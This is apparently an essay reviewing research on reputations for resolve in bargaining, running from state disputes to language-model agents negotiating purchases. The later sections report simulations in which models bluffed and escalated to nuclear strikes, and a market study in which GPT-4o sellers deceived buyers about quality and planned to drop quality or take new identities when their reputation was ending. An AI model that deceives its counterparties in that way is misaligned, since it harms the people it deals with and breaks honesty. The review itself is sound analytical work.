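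Wu and Wolford similarly found that, when a state could expect further disputes, its disputes were especially likely to escalate to force just after a change of leader or political institutions, and less likely as time passed. In a study of more than 200 coercive threats, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found that states gave in more readily when they expected no future challenges. Both results fit the chain-store models, in which a reputation is most valuable when many markets remain and has no value in the last one. They suggest that governments stand firm to build a reputation that will help them in later disputes, but not that the reputation does help them.

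The same concern can make a strong state's threats fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones partly because giving in once could invite further demands. The strong state could compensate by demanding less or offering something in return, but its strength makes it harder to judge how much is needed. A large manufacturer whose agent threatens a small supplier could face the same problem if the supplier expects that accepting $92 today will lead to a demand for $85 next year.

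Governments facing separatists are perhaps the closest political equivalent of Selten's chain store, with restless regions in place of towns. Barbara Walter's 2009 book *Reputation and Civil War* uses reputation to explain why separatist conflicts are so violent. A government may fight hard over a region of little value to deter other regions from rebelling. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that governments that concede to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. But a government with many discontented regions might both concede more often and face more revolts. Laboratory experiments can hold such circumstances fixed, and in one, Tingley and Walter found that people who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it.

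## Experiments with people

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a retreat, so a difference in what people then believe or do must come from the retreat. But the situations are artificial. Students play games for a few dollars, and survey respondents judge countries that may be fictional.

### Playing the chain store for money

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play Selten's game with eight entrants. Ordinary monopolists often fought all the early entrants, as Kreps and Wilson's model predicts, but they did so even in sessions where the experimenters had included no tough monopolists. The players may have had the doubt the model requires anyway, since nobody could be sure that everyone else would reason back from the last round. Several other predictions of the model failed.

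In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) ran the same game at Princeton with either four or eight entrants. One defender in three was tough. An ordinary defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out. If the entrant challenged, the defender earned 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Entrants knew these figures and saw how the defender had answered every earlier challenge, but they didn't know whether it was tough. Subjects earned $18 to $30 for slightly under an hour.

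With these payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's model predicts that undecided entrants challenge 36% of the time. It also predicts that the first three of eight entrants never challenge, but that some challenge from the start when there are only four.

| | Theory, eight entrants | Theory, four entrants | What people did in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entrant challenges | Never | 36% of the time | Most of the time |
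| Ordinary defender fights the first entrant | Always | Sometimes | Less than half the time |
| Ordinary defender fights late entrants | Less and less often | Less and less often | Often, up to the second-to-last |

The number of entrants made little difference, except in the first round, where its effect was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Ordinary defenders fought 24 percentage points less often when they had eight entrants to deter than when they had four. Deterrence appeared later than in the theory. From the third entrant on, people tended to stay out if the defender had never backed down.

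Much of the mismatch arose because some ordinary defenders gave way every time and others nearly always fought. One subject advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time", overlooking the 300 points for each entrant that stays away. Others learned with practice to fight early, but even in the fourth repetition ordinary defenders gave way to the first entrant about half the time. They improved less at the end of the game, where a pointless fight lost them few points and was harder to recognise as a mistake.

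Defenders who gave way early were also more likely to give way again. Entrants who took one retreat as a sign of more to come were therefore right, though not quite for Kreps and Wilson's reason. In their model, an early retreat is unexpected and shows that the defender is calculating, but here it often showed that the defender wasn't thinking about later entrants at all. A seller that sees a purchasing agent concede on the first of fifty orders might likewise suspect that the agent wasn't designed to consider the other forty-nine.

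When Tingley and Walter ran the game for a single round, ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so the players did not simply enjoy fighting. Entrants may have had motives besides money, though. An entrant who stayed out earned 95 points while the defender earned 300, and some complained that the game was unfair. Challenging narrowed that gap whether or not the defender fought.

Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that Jung and colleagues gave players so few choices that we can learn little about real markets from the results. In a classroom experiment with several markets, incumbents only sometimes achieved a monopoly, and Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that researchers still had no design that reliably produced predatory pricing. This is a serious problem for research on price wars, but it matters less for the purchasing agent, whose choice between leaving and staying is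 much like the one in the laboratory.

### What observers look at

Entrants in the laboratory had almost no information except the defender's record. Outside the laboratory, observers also know something about power and interests, and Press thought they rely on these instead of the record. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, tested what people use when they have all this information. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which the features of each case vary independently and at random, so researchers can measure the influence of each. They found that ordinary citizens are "intuitive deterrence theorists" who pay attention to capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, so Press's explanation and Schelling's can both describe the same observer.

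In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth measured how much a country's past actions affect people's predictions of what it will do next. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Some read that A had stood firm in its last two disputes with B, and others that it had backed down in both. The first group put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 80% on average, and the second at 35%. The gap was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equally strong.

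A second experiment, in February 2015, used the United States and Iran instead of countries identified by letters. Renshon and colleagues adapted a Brookings Institution war game in which nuclear talks have collapsed, terrorists backed by Iran have killed American tourists, and the US Navy is blockading the Straits of Hormuz. Respondents had their own opinions about these countries and much more to read, but Iran's record still moved their estimate of its resolve from 32% to 66%.

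These effects are large, but they are differences between a firm record and a record of retreats. Neither experiment had a version with no record. If respondents would have guessed 60% for Country A knowing nothing of its past, the retreats lowered its credibility by 25 points and standing firm raised it by 20. If they would have guessed 40%, nearly all of the effect came from standing firm.

For the same reason, the Iran experiment doesn't refute Mercer. Americans presumably wanted Iran to back down, so by his theory they would attribute its firmness to character and its retreats to circumstances. That would also produce a difference between the two groups. The results do count against the stronger claim that observers ignore the past, but Country A's record was an easy test because it consisted of two identical results against the same opponent.

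### Who gets the reputation

Renshon and colleagues also varied whether the earlier disputes had taken place under the current leader. They expected observers to attach a reputation to whoever seemed to make the decisions. In the first experiment, some respondents read that Country A's leader had complete control of foreign policy. Past conduct moved their estimates by 51 points if the same leader had been in charge during the earlier disputes and by 28 points if a different leader had, so more than half of the effect remained when the leader changed.

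The leader's own part was smaller, but still 16 points, when the leader had very little influence over foreign policy and so could hardly have been responsible. In the Iran experiment, the leader's part was 11 points for an influential leader and 5 for a weak one. If reputations mostly survive a change of leader, that would help explain why Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no clear change in the effect of a retreat once the leader had gone.

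By the same reasoning, a seller should care who decided that the purchasing agent would stay and pay $100. If the manufacturer lets the agent's language model choose when to walk away, sellers learn mainly about the model from the retreat, and they should disregard much of the agent's record once the model is replaced. If the manufacturer sets the limits itself, sellers learn about the manufacturer, whose reputation would then outlast the model and might extend to its other agents. Sellers have to guess when the log doesn't record who set the limits, and the result for weak leaders suggests that people will partly blame the agent either way.

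Danielle Lupton, whose work on Khrushchev found that leaders acquire reputations of their own, also ran an experiment on how these reputations begin. Participants followed a new foreign leader through a summit, negotiations and a crisis, and chose what to read at each stage. Firm statements affected their judgments about as much as firm behaviour did. Early impressions influenced later ones, and leaders gained or lost standing depending on whether they met the expectations their own statements had created. This supports the idea that an agent loses more credibility by threatening to leave and then staying than by asking for $92 and then paying $100.

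Lupton also concluded that statements matter most at the first meeting, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their effect was only about 0.15 standard deviations larger at the summit than at the later stages, and the confidence intervals for both comparisons include zero.

### Toughness in other matters

A reputation might also come from dealings unrelated to the dispute. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, which his national security adviser called "Reagan's first foreign policy decision". Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that foreign observers can learn from such a choice if it involves the same kind of sacrifice as a war and the leader cares enough about the outcome.

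The second condition comes from the problem of bluffing. A weak leader may fight in a minor crisis just to look strong in the next one, so observers learn little from the fight. A leader facing a revolt at home is probably thinking about survival rather than what foreign governments will conclude, so the response is more likely to be sincere. In the formal model, a domestic choice can reveal as much about resolve as a past crisis, or more, if the stakes for the leader are high enough.

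In June 2021 Goldfien and colleagues tested this on 1,878 respondents recruited online. Each read about five possible leaders of a fictional country, Arcadia, and judged whether each would send the navy into a disputed sea if the United States blockaded it. The leaders' histories varied at random.

| What the leader had done | Increase in the share of leaders judged likely to use force |
|---|---|
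| Fought in a past international crisis | 26 points |
| Used violence against protesters | 24 points |
| Taken power in a coup | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on a domestic policy | 7 points |
| Given a controversial speech | About 2 points |

The difference between the top two is small enough to be due to chance. In a further experiment, which asked 486 respondents about a future leader of China, that near-equality disappeared, and no single domestic choice mattered as much as a past crisis. Respondents may also have reacted partly to cruelty. If they think a leader who shoots protesters is a bad person, they may expect aggression from that leader without having learned anything about how much loss the leader would tolerate. About three quarters agreed that such choices reveal a leader's disposition, but that answer fits either explanation.

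If the purchasing agent pursued a late-delivery claim at great expense, sellers of bearings might learn something about how it bargains over price. They would learn more if the claim was so important to the manufacturer that impressing other sellers could not have been the reason. They would learn little from a dispute with no similar costs.

### Beliefs about beliefs

So far, only the observer's view of the actor has changed. But the actor may know what the observer now thinks, and this can change how firm it is willing to be. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, call beliefs about other people's beliefs higher-order beliefs, and argue that they account for much of a reputation's effect.

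Suppose a seller reads that the purchasing agent walked out last month and now thinks the agent is 10 percentage points more likely to walk out again. The agent knows the seller has read this and expects it to give in more readily, so the agent becomes more willing to hold out. The seller can foresee this and raises its estimate by another 5 points, which gives the agent more reason to hold out, and so on. If each increase is half the size of the one before, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., or 20 points. Half of that comes from what the walkout revealed about the agent, and half from what each side thinks the other has concluded. Backing down would lower the seller's estimate through the same process.

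A survey experiment studied "quasi-elites", respondents chosen to resemble policymakers more closely than the general public does. Higher-order beliefs accounted for 40% to 70% of the effect of past behaviour, so the total effect was 1.7 to 3.3 times what it would have been if the observer had only revised its opinion of the actor.

The multiplier depends on each side knowing what the other knows. If the agent doesn't know that the seller has read its log, it has no reason to become firmer or softer, and a seller that knows this should stop at the first 10 points. A single retreat would do more damage if it appeared in a public log that everyone is known to consult than if the news were passed on privately.

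People can also be wrong about each other's beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window to show she can't swerve. If the other driver wrongly thinks she has a spare under the seat, she can no longer swerve but is no more believable than before.

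Khrushchev made a mistake of this kind over Berlin. He had exaggerated Soviet missile strength, and American worry about a "missile gap" persuaded him that the Americans believed him, so he escalated the dispute. American officials knew he was exaggerating, and they let him find out by leaking what they knew to NATO units known to be penetrated by Soviet agents. He then backed down. The officials who arranged the leak had reason to attribute his retreat to the failed bluff rather than to timidity, which may partly explain why Press found that they still considered Soviet threats credible.

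### When fighting makes a state look weaker

In all of these experiments, standing firm improves or at least protects an actor's reputation. The political scientist Joshua Schwartz argues in his doctoral thesis, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), that standing firm can also damage it. A war can leave a country's public and leaders unwilling to fight another. Foreign governments can see this war-weariness and lower their estimate of the country's resolve.

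The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), an account of the research, which the foundation helped to fund, gives four conditions that make such a backlash more likely:

- the aim of the war is to change another country's regime, and not just to restrain its aggression abroad;
- the country has few direct security interests at stake;
- the war costs many lives and a lot of money;
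- the country loses.

Schwartz ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain, on members of the public and members of the British Parliament. He combined these with dispute statistics, party manifestos and historical cases. He found that backing down harms a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But fighting also harms it if signs of war-weariness follow, and this harm can equal or exceed what the state gained by not backing down. The *Journal of Politics* has accepted an article from the project, and the foundation said in March 2026 that it would appear in an upcoming issue.

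Unlike sceptics such as Mercer and Press, Schwartz accepts that observers learn from a retreat, but he adds that they go on learning after a fight begins. His theory suggests a different reading of the evidence about Saddam Hussein, who concluded from the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia that Americans were unlikely to accept casualties. In both places the United States had sent troops where it had few security interests, then withdrew after losing some of them. President Bill Clinton had argued in October 1993, after 18 American soldiers died in Somalia, that leaving would make it "open season on Americans". The retreat may have taught Saddam what Clinton feared, but the United States could have avoided it by not sending troops in the first place.

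Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to President Donald Trump, expected the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2026 to strengthen deterrence, because nobody would now doubt that the United States carries out its threats. Polls soon showed fairly strong opposition to the war among Americans, which under Schwartz's theory could weaken deterrence instead. Schadlow and Schwartz could both be partly right if other governments come to expect the United States to launch more air strikes but be less willing to endure a long war.

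An AI agent's principal can grow tired of walkouts even though the software doesn't. If the purchasing agent walks out on five orders and pays $104 each time, the manufacturer has spent an extra $20,000. Its finance director might then tell the agent to accept anything below $103. A seller that learned of this instruction would insist on $100 with more confidence than before the walkouts. The agent's log would still contain no case of it backing down, so sellers with good contacts at the manufacturer would predict the agent's behavior better than those who only read the log.

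### From vignettes to real disputes

A respondent who misjudges Arcadia loses nothing. Renshon and colleagues suggest that this could make the measured effects too small, because people with little at stake pay less attention and think less carefully than a government would. But the effects could also be too large, because the past record is hard to miss in such a short text. In the Country A experiment, which offered a bonus for remembering, 82% of respondents could recall all four of the facts that the researchers had varied. A minister with a hundred cables to read might never notice a retreat in someone else's dispute. Renshon and colleagues accept that their experiments are better evidence of an effect's existence and direction than of its size.

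The public appears to be a reasonable substitute for officials in these experiments. Goldfien and colleagues cite Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 48 pairs of experiments, each pair run on an elite sample and a public one. Of 162 effects, 88% did not differ detectably between the two. Elite samples are usually small, so the comparison could have missed some real differences, but there is no sign that officials generally respond in the opposite way.

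The experiments can't show that Press misread his documents, because officials in a crisis know far more about the present than any survey respondent and may not write down how the past influenced them. But the results make it harder to believe that the officials he studied couldn't draw the inference or had learned to avoid it.

Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, ran an experiment in China on whether American conduct in one crisis affects deterrence in another. Reading about a weak American response in Ukraine lowered respondents' opinion of American resolve but did not change their attitudes on Taiwan. A retreat can evidently damage a reputation without making a challenge elsewhere more attractive, perhaps because people think the United States cares about the two places differently or because other considerations matter more to them.

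By contrast, Tingley and Walter's players acted on what they had seen and challenged defenders who had backed down. The rules and payoffs were the same in every round, which is not true of Ukraine and Taiwan.

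## Simulations with language-model agents

Many of the sellers that the purchasing agent meets may also be programs, which might interpret a record of retreats differently from the people in these experiments. Researchers can study this by having language models play both sides of a dispute, repeating the game as often as they like and reading what each model writes before it acts. These written reasons are useful but not conclusive, because a model may give a reason that had little to do with its choice.

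### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army.

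Each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal (what it said it would do) and an action (what it actually did), which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards. Their actions came from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Whichever side acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

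Each model saw a list of its opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns, with a note of whether they matched, so an unfulfilled threat dropped off the list after five turns. A separate memory kept any case where the opponent had gone far beyond its signal with a nuclear-level move. These cases could influence a model for ten turns or more, losing about 15% of their weight each turn. The models also rated each other's credibility every turn, both on whether recent signals had matched actions and on whether the opponent followed through on its threats and aims.

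Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns at the latest, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

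### Restraint that opponents noticed

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often made many threats but did little. Over the whole tournament it made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude. In one game it retreated from threatening a nuclear strike to announcing only that it was considering nuclear weapons. Three turns later, Claude wrote that this "proves they lack true resolve", and Claude went on to win. In another game Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer.

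These passages are good evidence that a language model can use a record of retreats as Schelling feared. They also count against Mercer's desires hypothesis as a description of language models. Claude's goal was for its opponent to back down, so under that hypothesis it should have attributed the retreat to circumstances. Instead, it mainly blamed a lack of resolve, although the same passage described the opposing leaders as trapped by domestic constraints.

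GPT-5.2's defeats are weaker evidence that backing down damages credibility than Claude's written reasons are. The rules gave territory to the more aggressive side, so a restrained player would have lost territory even against an opponent with no memory of its past moves. To show that GPT-5.2's record contributed to its defeats, Payne would have had to hide that record from some opponents and compare the results.

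The success rate of threats doesn't clearly show a damaged reputation either. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 conditional threats Payne counted, or 27%. GPT-5.2's threats worked 27% of the time and Claude's 29%, although Claude more often acted on its warnings. If opponents had learned to ignore GPT-5.2, its rate should have been noticeably lower than Claude's. But Claude made only 34 of these threats, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

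The 27% is also hard to interpret by itself. A threat counts as a failure if the opponent stayed where it was, even if the opponent would otherwise have escalated. The figure also needs to be compared with turns on which nobody made a threat.

Opponents rated GPT-5.2 "highly credible" on following through 51% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude and 26% for Gemini. This is surprising because GPT-5.2 so often failed to back up its threats. Payne explains that opponents attacked GPT-5.2 because they believed its signals of restraint. It had a fairly good reputation for doing what it said but a poor one for resolve. A seller might likewise insist on $100 because it completely trusted the purchasing agent to pay.

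### When the record misled

Deadlines raised the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a typical game from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000. Several opponents had relied on its earlier restraint.

In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

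In a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini cited this kind of mismatch between signals and actions when it predicted another conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes and won. Chance helped, because the simulation sometimes escalated nuclear-level actions by a few steps to represent accidents, and it turned these strikes into all-out nuclear war. An accident also escalated GPT-5.2's final move in a game that Gemini lost after five turns.

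These opponents extrapolated from earlier turns of the same crisis, not from how GPT-5.2 had played in other games, because the memory that Payne describes covers only the current game. The record was accurate, but GPT-5.2's incentives had changed. Earlier in the game, it could put off a dangerous decision to a later turn, but on the last turn, a player that was behind would certainly lose if it held back. An observer using Press's current calculus, which is based on present interests and power, might have predicted the attack. Claude and Gemini each mentioned the danger in their notes but still predicted something milder.

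Kreps and Wilson's model can't produce this reversal, because its payoffs are the same in every market and an ordinary incumbent always gives way in the last one. A purchasing agent's incentives can change in a similar way. Suppose it has paid $100 a bearing on six orders in a row and, with its budget for the year almost used up, can afford only $92 on the seventh. A seller that relies on the log will insist on $100 and lose the sale.

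According to Payne, opponents also failed to adapt to a pattern in Claude's record. At low levels of the ladder, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included nuclear demonstrations and limited nuclear strikes, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. The memory that opponents received included these mismatches. A purchasing agent could similarly keep its word on small orders, where doing so costs little, so a seller would be unwise to assume it will do the same on a large one.

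The effect of deadlines is less certain than the results suggest. Payne tied deadlines to particular scenarios instead of assigning them at random, and some of these scenarios also included a warning that defeat would destroy the model's country or government. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to that warning. But it used nuclear weapons even in the mildest scenario with a deadline, a race for mineral rights, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time.

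### Nobody conceded

The study can't measure how a concession affects credibility, because no model made one in more than 650 choices, although the ladder had eight options for giving way, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats come closest to backing down, but bluffing while fighting on at a low level is different from openly giving an opponent something.

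Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to capitulate, or that they may think any concession would ruin their reputation. The scenarios could also explain the models' reluctance to back down. In one, the models read that if they backed down or looked weak, their partners would defect to the rival. In another, the model playing the declining power read that backing down would set off challenges around the world. In a game based on that scenario, Claude played both sides and there were no other players, yet one side wrote that "every rival worldwide" would notice if it backed down.

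Payne writes that the models brought up credibility and reputation spontaneously, but their instructions required them to assess credibility every turn, and one leader's profile listed it among his main concerns. The models' language is therefore weak evidence of how often they would think of reputation in an ordinary negotiation. The simulation also had no third party that could watch a retreat and act on it later, as the next seller of bearings could.

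Language models don't always refuse to concede. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a game where players trade coloured chips that they value differently. The models tended to propose cautious trades that left plenty for the other side, and other models usually accepted. Players who can both gain from a trade have more reason to be generous than players in a nuclear crisis, which suggests that the setting explains at least part of the stubbornness in Payne's games. Newer models have replaced all those in both studies and may behave differently.

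### Trust scores in repeated negotiations

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a market, because the same participants keep meeting. Five agents negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal needs four votes. One agent secretly wants to prevent any deal. It can pass off its obstruction as hard bargaining, and one or two of the honest agents really are hard bargainers. The group plays 20 games in a row. When they negotiate, the agents have no transcripts of earlier games, only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, which they update after every game.

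The agents soon identified the obstructor. By the fifth game, in the version with two hard bargainers, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments with each of three scoring methods. But having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. Many games failed because one honest hard bargainer rejected an acceptable deal along with the obstructor. That agent had usually identified the obstructor but almost never noticed that its own vote would decide the outcome.

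Agents reached agreement more often only when Sarker and colleagues told them how to use the scores when making proposals and voting. The largest gain was 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5% of games, for Grok-4.1-Fast in the version with one hard bargainer. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but gained at most 16 points. The instructions produced no significant gain when the scores were fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random.

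In a further test, Grok agents received the instructions along with scores that other Grok agents had formed without the instructions. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the version with one hard bargainer, so the agents that formed the scores had useful information but did not act on it. A seller's agent could make the same mistake if it read that a buyer had backed down, correctly judged the buyer to be soft, and then quoted the same price as before. Myrick and Wang's respondents in China showed a similar gap between judgment and action.

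The scores measured whether a party negotiated in good faith, not its resolve. In one method, agents counted good and bad events. Breaking a commitment was a bad event, and so was demanding an option, rejecting it when it was offered, and then demanding it again. Under the rules, firmness, rejections and unmet demands did not count against a party by themselves, so a buyer could hold out for $92 without losing trust. If it threatened to leave and then paid $100, it might lose trust for an unexplained reversal or gain some for a compromise that it explained.

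Another method relied heavily on how parties voted, and agents using it sometimes mistook firmness for sabotage. With this method, Gemini agents ranked an honest party below the obstructor in about 10% of comparisons. When they voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. If sellers used a similar method, they could mistake a purchasing agent that walked out to show resolve for an obstructor.

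When the agents could choose their own criteria, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none to obstruction. A concession might therefore make other agents trust a buyer more, even as it makes the buyer look easier to pressure. Sarker and colleagues didn't vary who conceded, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be larger.

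### Planning for the last round

In the chain-store models, an ordinary player stops protecting its reputation once nobody is left to impress. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for this behaviour in a simulated ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all of them GPT-4o. A good product cost $4 to make and a poor one $2, and sellers could advertise either as good and charge $8. A seller therefore earned $4 on a good product and $6 on a poor one advertised as good. Buyers discovered the quality after paying and then rated the seller.

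Every round, Lei and colleagues asked the sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations. Every seller said it would switch to poor products. When asked about having many bad reviews, 63% said they would take a new identity. These answers fit the theory, but the questions were leading. The one about the market closing described selling poor products as the way to maximise profit.

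The sellers' actions were milder than their plans. In an average run, they passed off poor products as good in about 46 of 357 sales, or 13%. When they did so in the last three rounds, they wrote more openly about deception in their reasoning. In a version where sellers could back their claims with a deposit they would forfeit for lying, false sales fell to 14.

The ratings had no effect on sales because the buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. Sellers therefore had nothing to lose by cheating from the first round. But according to their instructions, a higher rating might attract more buyers, so they may have been protecting a reputation that had no value. This means the study can't show when GPT-4o would give up a valuable reputation. Other models may also behave differently at the end, as they did in Affonso's games.

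If bearing sellers expected purchasing agents to reason like this, they would pay less attention to an agent's past walkouts when they knew it was placing its last order.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies randomly assigns whether an agent backs down and then measures how others treat it. No published experiment with language models seems to do this, although two recent papers come close.

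*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports on games in which one agent holds money and another tries to talk it into handing some over. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less went on to give up everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first concession was between $25 and $50, and 95% when it was above $50. A large first concession is therefore a good reason to expect more. But this doesn't show that the first concession caused the later ones, because an agent that gives in easily is likely both to start with a large concession and to end up with nothing. The figures also describe behavior within a single game, so they don't show what a new counterpart would do after reading about that game.

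*From Apology to Action* (2026) has a more useful design. It specifies how the previous round ended, then has agents decide whether to apologise and offer compensation before choosing to cooperate or defect in the next round. The study is about defection, but researchers could specify an earlier concession in the same way.

Suppose many language-model sellers each negotiate with the purchasing agent over 1,000 bearings. Before quoting a price, each seller reads a log of one earlier negotiation. The researchers write five versions of the log and randomly assign one to each seller.

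| What the log shows | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| The agent threatened to leave, then paid $100 | This is the retreat |
| The agent threatened to leave, then left | This is the costly display |
| The agent asked for $92 without a threat, then paid $100 | It separates conceding from failing to carry out a threat |
| Another company's agent threatened to leave, then paid $100 | It separates the agent's reputation from news about prices |
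| The agent bought something else without any dispute | It provides a starting point for comparison |

The fourth log is necessary because a seller that reads about a $100 sale learns that somebody was willing to pay $100, and it might then insist on that price without having formed any opinion of the agent. The fifth log shows whether retreating lowers credibility or standing firm raises it. Renshon and colleagues' experiments couldn't separate these two effects.

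In the new negotiation, the agent follows a fixed script and threatens to leave unless the seller accepts $92. The researchers record whether the seller insists on $100. The agent behaves identically every time, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the logs. Qian and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving people and models the same starting conditions.

The researchers should estimate the agent's credibility from the sellers' choices rather than ask sellers to rate it first, as Payne did, because the question might make them think about reputation. A seller whose bearings cost $84 each to make risks $8 of profit per bearing to gain another $8 when it insists on $100, so it should insist only if it thinks the chance of a walkout is below 50%. The cutoff is 20% if the bearings cost $60 to make and 80% if they cost $90. The researchers could vary the production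 cost to find the point at which sellers stop insisting, and so estimate how likely sellers think a walkout is.

The experiment must also be large enough to detect an effect that would change what the agent should do. If ten more sellers will read the log and each price cut saves $8,000, spending $4,000 to leave is worthwhile only if leaving makes each seller at least 5 percentage points less likely to insist than retreating would (10 × 0.05 × $8,000 = $4,000). If about half the sellers insist, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 negotiations with each log to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. They should also use several different models as sellers, because they would learn little about other models from 1,600 runs of one.

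The same experiment could test other claims about reputation. Some logs could include the other supplier's price, to see whether sellers excuse a retreat when leaving would have cost $20,000. Some sellers could learn that the manufacturer has since replaced the agent's language model. Others could learn that the agent has run out of budget, to test whether sellers rely too much on the record when incentives change, as GPT-5.2's opponents did. Assigning this information at random would avoid a problem in Payne's study, where deadlines were tied to particular scenarios.

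Another group of sellers could receive the results of an independent test of how the agent bargains. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, such outside information weakens the incentive to fight for a reputation, so the log should make less difference to these sellers. Half of each group could also receive instructions on how to use the log. If only those sellers changed their prices, the others probably read the log but failed to use it, as the agents in Sarker and colleagues' study did.

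In a second stage, a language model could replace the script and decide whether to leave. Some agents would know that the seller had read the log and others would not. If the log had a larger effect when the agent knew the seller had read it, that would support Dafoe and colleagues' argument that beliefs about beliefs multiply the effect of a reputation.

Even a very large version of this experiment would probably overstate the effect of a retreat in a real market, because every seller in the experiment would see the log.

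## What deployed agents' records show, and about whom

In late 2026, a seller would struggle to find any log of a purchasing agent's earlier negotiations. Agents already negotiate and buy things for people. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body developing standards for agent transactions. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he writes that it is still unresolved who is on the other end of such a transaction and how anyone could confirm it. Most systems that companies and researchers have designed for agents address that problem by recording whether an agent is genuine, whether its principal authorised a purchase, or how others rated it. None seems to have a standard place for recording a threat or a concession.

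### What the records contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would carry or link to information such as test results, standing instructions and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number links to its maintenance history. Anyone dealing with the instance could receive the ID, and auditors or regulators might see it too. The past incidents it covers are harms and malfunctions, so giving way on price, such as by paying $100 for a bearing, would hardly count. A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), expects counterparties to demand more information from IDs as agents take on more complex work. It also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. A seller that searched for buyers with a history of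 giving way would be doing a milder version of this.

Public registries hold the largest set of actual records. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard, live since January 2026, for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little activity.

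Each rating in the registry consists of a number, up to two labels chosen by the reviewer, and a note of whether the reviewer has withdrawn it. It can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. The common labels concern things like trust, response time and contract risk, and none that Xiong and colleagues report refers to threats or concessions. A seller could invent a label for backing down, but it would be rating its customer, the purchasing agent, and the standard was designed for customers to rate the agents that work for them.

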